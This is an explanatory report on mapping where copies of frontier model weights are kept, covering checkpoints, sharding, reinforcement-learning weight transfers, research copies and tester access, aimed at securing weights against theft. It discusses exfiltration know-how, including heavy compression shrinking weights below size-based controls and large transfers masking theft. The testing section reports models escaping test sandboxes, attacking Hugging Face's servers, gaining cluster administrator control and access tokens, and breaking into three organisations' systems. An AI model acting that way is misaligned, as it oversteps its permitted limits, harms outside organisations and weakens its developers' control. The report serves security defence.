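# Where copies of frontier AI model weights are kept, and how to map them

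## Model weights and what counts as a copy

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable systems of its time. Its abilities are encoded in its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts over weeks or months until the model predicts text, images or sound well. To answer a question, a server converts it into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and converts the result into words. This does not change the weights, which are stored as files that anyone with access can copy exactly.

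A developer that has trained such a model soon holds its weights in many places. They are stored on the storage attached to the training machines, in backups, on servers that research teams use, and on the machines that run the model for users, many of which belong to other companies. There is little public evidence on how many copies exist. A developer needs a map of the copies to protect them, an auditor needs one to check the protection, and a regulator needs one to know who could run the model. Making this map requires a definition of a copy, which is not as obvious as it sounds.

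A study of weight security by the American policy research organisation RAND (2024) supplied much of the field's vocabulary. It uses "weights" to mean all the learnable parameters of a model. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* describes them as the parameters that training and fine-tuning optimise. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller body of chosen material, so a developer that fine-tunes a model ends up with a second, slightly different set of weights as well as the original.

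RAND concentrates on the weights because they are so expensive to produce. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting the cost of gathering data and years of research. Someone who obtains the weights avoids all these costs and needs only the model's architecture (the plan for how the numbers connect) and computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). RAND also thinks an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Prasad Kalyanaraman, who runs infrastructure services at Amazon's cloud business, went further in Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* (2024), saying that someone with the weights can recreate the architecture.

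Copying is also hard to reverse. NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, points out that developers who publish their weights cannot withdraw access, and that others can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that anyone may download, and mapping them would be of little use. The problem of securing and mapping copies therefore concerns models whose developers keep the weights closed.

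### How large a set of weights is

Size follows from two numbers, the count of parameters and the bytes that each one takes up:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter, a common precision for finished weights. To serve users, engineers often convert the weights to a lower precision, which saves memory and speeds up the arithmetic. At 8 bits, the same model takes up 1 TB. Real file sizes differ slightly from these figures because engineers may keep some layers at higher precision. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given word, but the file has to contain them all, so its size should be calculated from the total parameter count.

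Estimates for real models are of the same order. RAND cites an outside estimate that GPT-4's size is in the terabytes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a model of that kind has 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, which comes to 3.6 TB. Neither figure comes from OpenAI.

### Why the weakest copy matters

RAND argues that copies matter because even if a developer protects its main copy against every known form of attack, the weights can still be stolen from a less secure copy somewhere else. A thief needs only one copy, and all copies are equally good.

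RAND describes 38 attack vectors, one of which is extra copies of sensitive data. It lists this vector among the ways of bypassing the main security system. Some of these copies are deliberate, such as a backup or a research team's working copy that the security team doesn't know about or hasn't bothered to secure. Others are leftovers that nobody guards because nobody knows they exist, such as checkpoints (saved states of a training run) or a duplicate that a researcher forgot to delete.

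The incidents that RAND lists under this heading all come from outside AI. Someone stole a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee kept records on 17.5 million people. Attackers found backups of user databases that Uber kept in a less secure environment. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted memory stick in the street with the airport's security arrangements on it. It is reasonable to infer that copies of model weights carry similar risks, because researchers copy weights for much the same reasons that office staff copy databases, although 2 TB of data is harder to lose by accident than a memory stick. RAND also counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of the weights of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

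RAND grades protection on five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for reaching it by 2028 or 2029.

As early as SL2, the level meant to stop opportunistic professional hackers, RAND applies its storage and access requirements to every copy on the organisation's network. It expects untracked copies to exist, and requires the developer either to prevent people from making copies that break the rules or to search the network for them regularly. RAND also considers it critical to gather all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on this.

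Where should a developer look? RAND names five primary environments in which weights need protection, and they make a fair outline of a model's life:

- **Training**, where the weights come into being.
- **Research**, where staff fine-tune and study the trained model. RAND leaves out research on smaller models.
- **Internal deployment**, the developer's own use of the model.
- **Public API deployment**, where outside customers send requests over an application programming interface and receive answers without touching the weights. RAND includes fine-tuning on customers' behalf.
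- **On-premises deployment**, where a separate organisation runs the model independently.

Only the on-premises case by definition places the weights with another organisation, though a cloud provider may well own the machines in the other four. The outline has no separate environment for backups, outside testers or the archive of a retired model. A developer that assigns one responsible team to each environment could therefore leave all three with no team responsible.

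### A rule for counting

A workable rule is to count as a copy anything from which the holder could run the model or a close equivalent. The rule assumes the holder has suitable hardware, since a determined holder can usually rent it. A close equivalent is a model that performs nearly as well as the original at the things that led the developer to guard it. A file's name, format and size don't affect whether it counts as a copy. The rule is hard to apply in eight cases.

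A large model's weights can take up a terabyte, more than the memory of any one of today's accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Engineers therefore usually split the weights into shards, each on its own device or in its own file. One shard does not count as a copy, because a model cannot answer questions with only, say, an eighth of its weights. Brown and colleagues similarly assume that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole.

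A complete set of shards in one building counts as one copy, however many devices it occupies, because whoever controls the building can put the shards together. If the shards are split between two buildings that one organisation controls, they count as one copy at two sites. A set with only nine of its ten shards is harder to classify. Further training can repair some kinds of damage to a model, but how well it could replace a missing tenth is uncertain, so the cautious course is to count a nearly complete set as a copy.

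**An encrypted file with its key elsewhere** counts as a copy, and the map records the key's location beside it. The company storing the file cannot run the model without the key, but the developer can bring file and key together whenever it likes, so the developer holds a copy on that company's premises. Other people may be able to get the key too. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of defence, certain people in operations or legal departments may have emergency access to all the relevant encryption keys. Leaving encrypted files off the map would also make a well-run developer appear to have almost no stored copies, because RAND expects encryption of stored weights from SL1 upwards, and RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists it among the basic controls for deployed models.

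**A lower-precision build** is a copy. It is often the version the public uses, and Brown and colleagues note that developers commonly serve models at a half or a quarter of their original size. The 8-bit build of the invented model is half the size of the 16-bit set and is equally a copy.

**An early checkpoint** is usually not a copy of the finished model, though it needs its own entry. A model a tenth of the way through training is a different and weaker model, and the holder would need the remaining training data and most of the computing to finish it. A checkpoint from the last days of training does count as a copy. For checkpoints in between, capability is a better guide than the date they were saved. Thiergart and colleagues apply their draft to "covered models", which pass capability thresholds that the organisation itself designates. A developer can run the same tests on a checkpoint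 and count it as a copy if it passes those thresholds, but should also count it until the tests have been run.

**A fine-tuned adapter without its base model** is not a copy. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a large model behaves, and it is useless without that model. If the base model is on the same server, only the base model counts as a copy, however many adapters are stored with it. Fine-tuning that alters all the weights is different because it produces a complete new set, which is normally a close equivalent of the original.

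**A distilled model** is usually not a copy. Distillation trains a second model on the first model's answers, so the second model's weights are new. Brown and colleagues report that models outsiders distill using only query access typically fall well short of the original. A developer distilling its own model has better access and may get much closer. RAND lists distillation among the attack vectors because the resulting model can be functionally equivalent to the original, and a distilled model should count as a copy where tests show that it is. This is the most contestable of the verdicts, because a stricter definition could require a copy's weights to descend from the original weights. That definition may be better for ownership disputes, but descent doesn't matter when the question is who could run the model or something as good.

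**Weights held in memory for an hour** count as a copy for that hour, because the holder is running the model. Copies take three forms. A stored copy is on durable storage, such as a file system or backup tape. A cached copy is on a serving machine's local disk or in its main memory, ready for a quick start. A loaded copy, which engineers call a replica, is in accelerator memory. A loaded copy may vanish when the machine restarts, but it can also be the most exposed of the three. Thiergart and colleagues call for tamper protection of accelerator memory because the data there has to be unencrypted during computation. Even a short-lived copy gets a record, which includes how long the copy lasts.

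### Small files

How far model weights can be compressed affects what counts as a "close equivalent". Engineers who compress a model for serving want it to run fast afterwards, and existing methods keep quality high down to about a quarter of the original size. Brown and colleagues dropped the speed requirement and asked how small the weights could get if someone were willing to expand them later and repair the damage with a little more training.

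They tested this on two openly available models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. After compressing and expanding the weights, they trained the smaller model on 1 billion tokens, by their estimate about 0.01 per cent of its original training data, and the larger on only 50 million. They then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects where random guessing scores about 25 per cent. The last column below applies each rate to the invented model to calculate its size, and does not estimate the quality a model that large would keep.

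| Model tested by Brown and colleagues | Bits per parameter | MMLU accuracy (%) | Size of the invented 1-trillion-parameter model at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 16 | 56.5 | 2,000 GB |
| Qwen2-1.5B, compressed | 2.03 | 55.5 | 254 GB |
| Qwen2-1.5B, compressed | 1.15 | 54.9 | 144 GB |
| Qwen2-1.5B, compressed | 0.58 | 48.4 | 73 GB |
| Qwen2-7B, original | 16 | 70.5 | 2,000 GB |
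| Qwen2-7B, compressed | 3.01 | 65.5 | 376 GB |
| Qwen2-7B, compressed | 2.26 | 61.2 | 283 GB |
| Qwen2-7B, compressed | 1.5 | 48.5 | 188 GB |

In the 1.15-bit row, the smaller model shrank to about a fourteenth of its size (Brown and colleagues round this to sixteen-fold compression) and lost 1.6 points. At that rate, the same model scored 23.5 per cent with AQLM, an established method designed for fast serving, which is no better than guessing. To check that the repair training had not taught the model afresh, Brown and colleagues gave random weights the same training. Those scored 25.6 per cent, so the model's knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

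The test score somewhat understates the loss from compression. On ordinary web text, the same model's prediction error rose from 3.28 to 3.69. The larger model lost more, dropping 5 points at about 3 bits per parameter, where the established method did equally well, and 22 points at 1.5 bits. It also received only a twentieth of the repair training, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of less training. Brown and colleagues suspect that bigger models compress more easily, and they point to Llama-3-70B, whose weights stayed close to the originals at 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction. But they measured only how far the weights moved from the originals and did not run full evaluations of the model. It is therefore a conjecture that quality would hold up at the upper end of the "16× to 100×" in their abstract, and the hypothetical model is more than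 a hundred times larger than any model they tested for quality.

Even on the cautious reading, a small file size doesn't show that a file is harmless. A search of the developer's storage for files of about 1 or 2 TB would miss a 144 GB version of the invented model, and nobody can tell from its size whether that version is a close equivalent. It might be nearly as good as the original, or it might be ruined, as Qwen2-7B was at 1.5 bits, when it scored below the intact model with 1.5 billion parameters. It is therefore sensible to presume that any file made by compressing the full weights counts as a copy until a test, run after some repair training, shows otherwise.

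The result also bears on what the security literature assumes about model size. RAND assumes that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. For one of their central controls, Thiergart and colleagues assume that protected models are much larger than the outputs that need to leave the protected area, and they say that developers need other controls where this is not true. If the compression results carry over to large models, the relevant size is that of the smallest compressed version from which someone could restore the model. Training models to resist compression has helped little so far. Brown and colleagues made a small model only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress.

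Copies of the same weights are identical, so a copy found in the wrong place ordinarily can't be traced to its source. In another experiment, which is more useful to a record-keeper, Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit mark in one layer of a model, with room for the time and the data centre or server of origin. The mark took a tenth of a second to compute, and they could still read it in full after a short round of fine-tuning. They did not test whether it would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

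### Copies, sites and custodians

With a rule in place a developer can arrive at a number of copies. Taken alone, that number misleads. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each copy runs a chance *p* of theft in a given year and that the chances are independent. With *n* copies, the chance of losing at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1 per cent, the risk is about 1 per cent with ten copies and 63 per cent with a thousand. These figures assume that the copies are independent, which they seldom are. A thousand loaded copies in one hall share the same guards, network and administrators. An intruder must defeat those controls to reach any copy, and can then probably reach all of them, so the other 999 may add little to the risk from the first. One more copy on an outside laboratory's server, with separate locks and staff, may add a great deal.

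So a count of copies needs two other measures alongside it. One is the number of sites, where a site is a single physical facility or cloud region that holds copies. Each new site adds a perimeter to guard and may bring the copies under another country's laws. Thiergart and colleagues treat the facility as the basic unit. Their draft requires every system with direct access to protected weights to be in a "weight enclave", an isolated network inside a single building, and prohibits direct network connections between enclaves. A cloud region can span several buildings, so a developer that counts regions will probably undercount facilities.

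A custodian is the organisation whose staff or systems control the machines that hold a copy. Each new custodian adds people whom the developer did not hire and may not be able to vet, and the developer knows about the custodian's security mainly through contracts and reviews. Courts and governments can also serve orders on each additional custodian.

The numbers of copies, sites and custodians can change independently. If the developer starts a hundred more replicas in a data centre it already uses, only the number of copies rises. If it stores a backup in a second facility of its own, the numbers of copies and sites both rise. If it moves its only copy from its own building to a cloud provider's and deletes the original, all three numbers stay the same but the custodian changes, so a record needs names as well as totals.

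The number of people with authorised access is worth recording, but it works better as a detail in the entry for each copy than as a fourth total. One engineer may have access to copies at a dozen sites, so adding up the people at each site would count the same person many times. The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how small this number should be. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless it falls to the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

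The count for the invented model starts on the day training ends, with one copy at one site under one custodian. This copy is a 2 TB set of 16-bit weights in the training cluster's storage. The 1 TB serving build will count as a second copy as soon as engineers make it.

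## Copies made during training and research

More than one copy of a model's weights exists on the day training ends. Over the weeks or months of a training run, engineers repeatedly save the unfinished model so that they can restart after a breakdown, and researchers take copies for their own work. These saved copies remain until somebody deletes them. The weights are also held in the memory of thousands of machines during the run, but those copies disappear when it stops.

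### Loaded copies during a run

A group of accelerators that holds one full set of shards can train a model, but it would take far too long to get through the training text. Engineers therefore use data-parallel training, in which they load the same weights into many identical groups and give each group different text. At the end of every step, the groups average the corrections they have calculated and all apply the result, which keeps their weights identical. Each group holds a complete set of weights, so each is a loaded copy.

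Meta's report on its 405-billion-parameter model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives enough detail to calculate how many copies of the weights were in use during training. Meta split each copy across 128 accelerators. It ran 64 copies in one stage of training, on 8,192 accelerators, and 128 in another, on 16,384. For the stage that taught the model to handle long documents, the report lists only 8 data-parallel groups, but each group contained 16 sets of accelerators that worked on different stretches of the same document using the same weights. Each set held a complete copy, so there were 8 × 16 = 128 copies, although an auditor who looked only at the data-parallel figure would have counted 8.

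Sharding, which divides data among the groups, can sharply reduce the number of copies. Each group needs the weights, the gradients (the corrections calculated at each step) and the optimizer's values (running averages that smooth those corrections), but storing all of them in every group wastes memory. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of a sharding method called ZeRO. The first level divides the optimizer's values, the second also divides the gradients, and the third divides the weights as well. A run with 128 groups therefore has 128 loaded copies of the weights at the first two levels. At the third level, the groups together hold one complete copy, and each briefly gathers the layers it needs. Meta chose a middle course in which each group gathered its weights and kept them until it had finished the step's calculations, so there were about 128 copies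 for most of each step.

Loaded copies in one hall share the same defences, so their exact number matters less for security than whether the training run spans several buildings. A run tolerates slow connections between data-parallel groups better than slow connections within them, so engineers who split a run across buildings will probably put whole groups in each. Google trained its largest first-generation Gemini model across multiple data centres, according to *Gemini* (2023). Each data centre probably held at least one complete set of weights, so a map made during such a run should list every one as a site.

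### What a checkpoint contains

Large training runs fail often. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and 419 of them were unexpected. *MegaScale* (2024) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, restarted a run on more than 10,000 accelerators over 100 times in several weeks. After each failure, engineers reload the latest checkpoint and repeat any work done since, so they have good reason to save often.

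A checkpoint is much larger than the finished model. Han and colleagues itemise it for a common form of training that calculates at 16 bits and keeps a more precise version of the weights for making small corrections:

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Invented 1-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit master weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Two 32-bit optimizer values | 8 | 8 TB |
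| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

*Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, gives a checkpoint size of 980 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, which fits the same arithmetic at exactly 14 bytes per parameter. Developers who use other number formats will get different totals. Applied Compute, a company that trains models with reinforcement learning, gives around 28 TB for a full checkpoint of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A checkpoint also records the position in the training data, the step number and a few other settings, but these take up little space.

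Only 2 TB of the invented 14 TB checkpoint is needed to run the model. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes ByteDance's checkpointing software, which writes the weights and the optimizer's data to separate files, so someone with access to the folder could take the weight files alone. Deleting the weight files would still leave a complete copy of the model, because the optimizer files contain the 32-bit master weights, which can be rounded to give the 16-bit weights again. A search that skips files labelled "optimizer" would miss that copy. A checkpoint stored in one place counts as one copy, although it contains the weights twice.

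All data-parallel groups have the same weights, so the software needs to save only one set, however many groups there are. Older systems had the first group save it, whereas Wan and colleagues divide the work among the groups so that no machine falls behind. At 14 bytes per parameter, the checkpoint for Meta's run would come to about 5.7 TB, or an average of 350 MB for each of 16,384 accelerators. Meta reported between 1 MB and 4 GB for each.

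### Where checkpoints go

Engineers save checkpoints in several tiers because some failures destroy more than others. If a program crashes, the machine's memory survives. If the machine fails, its memory is lost but its neighbour's is intact. A power failure can shut down a whole rack, and a fire can destroy the building. Engineers then restore from the nearest checkpoint that survives.

The table below lists the tiers a large developer might use. The lifetimes and the last column are judgements about how such systems usually work, because developers publish little about either.

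| Tier | What it is for | How long a checkpoint stays there | Who tends to forget it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory of the same machine | Restarting after a software crash | Minutes to hours, until a newer one replaces it | Security staff, because no file exists |
| Main memory of a neighbouring machine | Replacing a failed machine | Minutes to hours | Security staff, for the same reason |
| Local disk | Debugging and quick restarts | Until someone clears the disk | The engineer who ran the job |
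| Shared file system | The main record of the run | Months or years | The training team, once the model is finished |
| Object store | Cheap bulk storage, and passing files between regions | Until a deletion rule or a person removes it | The project's owner, after the project ends |
| Second-site backup | Surviving the loss of a building | As long as the backup schedule dictates | The training team, because another department runs the backups |

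The two memory tiers are the least visible. In ByteDance's system, each accelerator first writes its data to the machine's main memory, which takes several seconds. Training then continues while a background process moves the data to the shared file system. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), which tested a similar design on models of up to 70 billion parameters, sets aside 80 GB of main memory on every machine, enough across the cluster to hold about one full checkpoint. Main memory may therefore hold a complete set of weights at almost any moment of a run. This copy is most like a cached copy, because it is meant for a quick restart.

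Google considered regular saves to storage too slow for a run of that size, so its engineers instead kept redundant copies of the model's state in memory. When hardware failed, they recovered from an intact copy. The share of time spent on useful training rose from 85 to 97 per cent.

Han and colleagues combine three tiers: the machine's own memory, a neighbouring machine's memory and remote storage. They save small updates to memory often and complete states less often. Someone who holds both an update and the complete state it applies to can rebuild a newer version, but an update alone is not a copy. The neighbouring machine is in the same rack, so using its memory adds no site. The software clears old data from memory only after a complete state has reached remote storage, so memory holds more when that storage is slow. They tested a prototype on 16 accelerators with models of up to 40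 billion parameters, which is evidence of what engineers can build, but not of what frontier developers use.

Checkpoints in the shared file system last much longer. ByteDance found that evaluation jobs usually download a new checkpoint soon after it appears, and that the checkpoint is used less after that unless something has gone wrong in training. The company still keeps all checkpoint files "for traceability", but moves older ones to slower disks to save space on its fast drives. The files keep the same addresses in the file system, so a record that lists only addresses will not show that the weights are now on different machines.

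Storage space may not force a developer to delete much either. Meta had 240 petabytes of storage for training Llama 3, enough for about 42,000 checkpoints of 5.7 TB, although training data needed some of that space. Meta did not publish how many checkpoints it kept. Full lists are rare, but the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi published one when it released its models with their history. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists 380 checkpoints for six models, including 68 for the largest, which has 375 billion parameters and final weights of 758 GB. If all 68 are that size, their weights total about 52 TB, excluding optimizer data. A developer that keeps its weights closed might save more or fewer checkpoints.

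None of these training reports describes a backup at a second site. It is a reasonable guess that developers have such backups, because a fire in one building could otherwise destroy the result of a very expensive run.

Moving a checkpoint to a different number of machines can create more copies, because its shards have to be rearranged to fit. ByteDance's engineers used to run separate jobs that downloaded a checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded a new one. Each new checkpoint suited only one arrangement of machines, so it had little further use but still took up space. Over six months, Wan and colleagues counted 1,870 rearrangements to resume training, 13,080 to move a model from one stage of training to another and 19,844 for evaluation. Using the old method for all of them would have created 34,794 extra checkpoints, or about 190 a day. These figures cover text, image and video models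 of many sizes, so most would not have been copies of a frontier model. The newer software rearranges the shards while loading them and stores nothing extra, so the number of stored copies can depend heavily on which software a developer uses.

### Copies made by reinforcement learning

After a model has learned from text, developers train it further in a stage called post-training. Much of this now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing answers and adjusting weights run best on different software and often different machines. The machines that write answers therefore need their own loaded copies of the weights, and engineers have to update those copies every time training changes the weights.

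Training software and answering software usually divide the weights differently. *WeightBridge* (2026) explains that training layouts are chosen to suit large batches of text, while answering layouts are chosen to give quick replies and run several copies side by side. A transfer therefore has to regroup the shards and often convert their format. An auditor who compares the training machines with the answering machines will not find matching pieces, even though both sets hold the same model.

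The number of copies on the answering side depends on how many accelerators each one needs. Moonshot's instructions for its transfer tool, *checkpoint engine*, describe a test with 256 accelerators running 16 copies of a model, each spread over 16 accelerators. If a developer gives only the number of accelerators, their total memory limits how many copies they could hold. vLLM (2026), an open-source project that makes software for running models, moved Moonshot's Kimi K2 from 256 training accelerators to 128 answering ones in 7.53 seconds. The model has about 1 trillion parameters and takes up 2 TB at 16 bits. The 128 accelerators have about 10 TB of memory in total, so they could hold at most five copies, and probably fewer because the model also needs working space.

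*fabric-lib* (2025) reports that existing tools could take tens or hundreds of seconds to update a model of this size, while its method takes 1.3 seconds between the same numbers of accelerators. The transfer also produces a lower-precision build, because it converts the weights from 16 bits to 8. For Kimi K2's own training, Moonshot ran training and inference on the same machines and updated the whole model in under 30 seconds, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the model's technical report.

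These transfers make theft harder to spot inside a training cluster. When machines send each other 1 or 2 TB at every training step, one more transfer of that size does not stand out. The method in *fabric-lib* also writes directly into the memory of the machines that generate answers, without involving their software. Those machines may therefore have no log of the transfer, and the developer would have to get a record from the program that controls it.

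For mapping copies, the route that weights take matters more than how fast they move. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes sending weights directly from the training accelerators to every accelerator that generates answers, over a fast connection that bypasses main memory and object storage. This route leaves no stored copy when the run ends.

The coding-software company Cursor instead passed weights through cloud storage when training Composer 2, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the training machines uploaded the changes in the weights at every step to a shared bucket in S3, Amazon's object store. Uploading only the changes saved bandwidth, because they compressed to "a handful of gigabytes". Clusters in the United States and Europe, where another company, Fireworks AI, ran the software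 that generated the answers, downloaded the changes, and each cluster used the chain of changes to rebuild the full weights. The clusters needed no direct connection to the training machines.

This arrangement involves at least two other companies and two continents before the model has any users. It also makes the stored copies hard to recognise. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, each difference takes up 5 GB, and the bucket also holds the 2 TB of starting weights. Anyone with access to those 7 TB of data could rebuild 1,001 versions of the model. A search for files of a terabyte or more might find only the starting weights, or nothing if those were stored as many small shards. The differences are normally useless without the starting weights. But if the starting model is one that anyone can download, the differences are enough to rebuild the later versions, and the developer should count them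 as a copy.

Some developers avoid sending full weights by training only an adapter. In *PreFT* (2026), the machines that generate answers load the base model once, then receive only the updated adapter after each step. They still hold complete copies of the base model, but the run doesn't create a new full version at each step.

While a run continues, one entry in the record is enough for the whole group of answering copies, with its location, the number of copies and the source of its current weights. Updates don't need new entries because each one overwrites the last, so a run with 16 answering copies and 1,000 steps has 16 answering copies at any moment, not 16,000. Anything the transfers leave in storage needs its own entry.

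### Research copies

Post-training usually produces several models on the way to the finished one. For the largest K2-Horizon model, researchers trained five specialists from the same starting weights, in search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. They then merged the five into one model and trained it further. Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds and averaged models from experiments with different data or settings. Each specialist or experimental model is a complete set of weights, usually with its own checkpoints, and many will be nearly equivalent to the finished model.

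Some of these copies are hard to recognize as copies because of what they are used for. Meta had to run several experimental models after each round so that people could compare answers from two different models. It also trained a reward model, which scores answers, starting from the pre-trained weights of the main model. A reward model doesn't write answers, but most of its weights may be close to the original's, and further training might restore that ability. A cautious developer would treat it as a copy until tests showed otherwise.

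Other copies come from studying the model. Interpretability researchers, who study how the weights produce a model's behaviour, need to read and sometimes change the values that pass between layers. An ordinary customer interface does not allow this, so they load the model on machines where they can run their own code. A study of how an ability develops may need dozens of checkpoints. Engineers also make copies when looking for a fault. At ByteDance, users could save checkpoints to local disks for debugging and to shared storage for formal training. Local disks are convenient for short tasks, but the team that manages the shared storage won't see the copies on them.

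RAND thinks most uses of the weights do not require flexible read access to all of them. If that is right, many researchers could send their experiments to a shared loaded copy and get the results back without having the files. This should work well for measuring the model's answers or training an adapter. It is harder for interpretability, where researchers often don't know in advance which values they will want to see, and for fine-tuning that changes every weight, because it produces a new copy.

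None of the training reports discussed here gives the number of research copies. That number depends on how many people work with the weights and how well they clean up old copies, so it can't be calculated from the size of a cluster or model. A developer can find it only by searching its own systems for unrecorded copies.

### The invented model after training

Suppose the developer of the invented model keeps hourly 14 TB checkpoints from the last 24 hours of training and daily ones from the 60 days before that. It stores one copy of each checkpoint at the training site and another at a second site of its own.

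| Invented model | Versions | Stored copies | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly checkpoints | 24 | 48 | 672 TB |
| Daily checkpoints | 60 | 120 | 1,680 TB |
| All checkpoints | 84 | 168 | 2,352 TB |

The checkpoints add 168 stored copies of 84 versions. The 2 TB set of finished weights, which matches the newest checkpoint, brings the total to 169, held at two sites under one custodian. The run is over, so its loaded copies are gone. No chain of differences remains either, because this developer sent weights directly between machines during reinforcement learning. The total excludes research copies because the invented developer has not yet looked for them. All 2.35 petabytes would fit into about 1 per cent of the storage Meta had for Llama 3, so cost alone gives little reason to delete anything.

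The developer would do better to test the 168 checkpoints and keep the strictest protection for those that need it. Protecting them all as strictly as the finished model would be simpler and would avoid the risk of misjudging one, but researchers have good reasons to use old checkpoints. If every request takes a week to approve, some researchers will probably keep private copies.

Seven tests are enough to find the oldest of the 84 versions that passes the capability thresholds. Models generally improve as training goes on, so the developer can test a checkpoint from the middle of the sequence, then move earlier if it passes and later if it fails. Suppose the oldest passing version was saved 20 days before the hourly checkpoints begin. The 20 newest daily versions and the 24 hourly ones would then need the same protection as the finished model, a total of 88 stored copies. Test scores vary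 and progress is not perfectly smooth, so the developer should add a margin of several days.

Testing checkpoints one at a time can still understate what a thief could do with them. Meta made the final pre-trained version of Llama 3 by averaging checkpoints from the end of pre-training, and the K2-Horizon team also averaged late checkpoints for most of its models. The average can be better than any of the individual checkpoints. Someone who stole ten late checkpoints, each slightly below the threshold, might therefore make a model above it in a few minutes. The developer should test averages of neighbouring checkpoints as well as single ones, at least near the threshold.

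The last checkpoint before post-training deserves strict protection even if it follows instructions poorly and does badly on tests, because it represents most of the cost of the finished model. The largest K2-Horizon model learned from 15.1 trillion tokens in pre-training, compared with 1.9 trillion in the next stage and 330 billion in its final round of training on examples. A capable thief could repeat the post-training, which took 13.3 days for this model, and might prefer to start from this checkpoint because it has not yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Developers should therefore do some fine-tuning before they test the checkpoint's capabilities.

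A full checkpoint can also be worth more to a rival developer than the finished weights. Its optimizer values let the rival continue training from exactly where the original developer stopped, although the rival would need suitable data and a large cluster. A developer that wants to keep an old version only for research can save the 16-bit weights and discard the other 12 TB, which leaves the same number of copies but makes each one less useful to a thief.

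## Copies made for testing, inside and outside the developer

Once training ends, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and often asks outside organisations to test it too. Only some of these tests create new copies of the weights. A sandbox usually contains no weights, although news reports of a model "escaping from its sandbox" can give the impression that the weights were inside and got out.

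### What a sandbox contains

A sandbox is an isolated computer that runs a model's commands. OpenAI uses virtual computers in the cloud for this, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The model normally runs on accelerators elsewhere. A control program sends the model a task, and the model replies with a command, such as one to list the files in a folder. The program runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output to the model, which then sends the next command. The sandbox holds files, tools and sometimes a deliberately vulnerable program for the model to attack, but the model's weights never enter it.

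One loaded copy of a model can answer requests from many test runs at once, so the number of sandboxes reveals little about the number of copies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a July 2026 review of 141,006 runs of the company's cybersecurity tests. A handful of copies could have served all of those runs.

Anthropic was looking for cases like one OpenAI had just disclosed. That month, OpenAI's models had broken out of their sandboxes during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They exploited flaws in a service that supplied the sandboxes with software packages, used it to reach the internet, and ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. OpenAI reported no loss of weights in its technical account. The models could do this while running on OpenAI's own accelerators,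 because only their commands had to leave the sandbox.

Anthropic's review found three incidents involving its own models. The models had reached the internet from, or while working with, a test environment run by Irregular, which tests models for developers, and had broken into the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open, so the models didn't have to defeat any barrier to get online. Anthropic says that its model Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of these cases, and that the tests ran on infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems.

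An escape from a test sandbox can bring an attacker closer to the weights. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's tests gained administrator control of a cluster that supported the sandboxes and obtained access tokens for the service that manages the company's passwords and keys. OpenAI does not say whether those tokens could have given access to any storage that held weights. An auditor should ask where the sandbox ran, where the model ran, and which credentials could give access from one to the other.

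We can learn more about copies from OpenAI's clean-up than from the escape itself. The company moved the checkpoints of the family of research models involved to restricted storage, removed copies from the research locations where they had been, and began to change their encryption keys. It had locked down the family's weights by 23 July, but it did not shut down one further checkpoint, which had little traffic, until 29 July, even though the emergency had the whole company's attention.

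### Four ways to give a tester access

A developer can let a tester use a model in four main ways, which differ in the copies they create and in what the tester can learn.

| Arrangement | Copies it creates | What the tester can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shared API | None | How the model behaves with the safeguards that ordinary users get |
| Dedicated endpoint | Loaded copies in the developer's fleet | What the model can do before release, perhaps with safeguards off |
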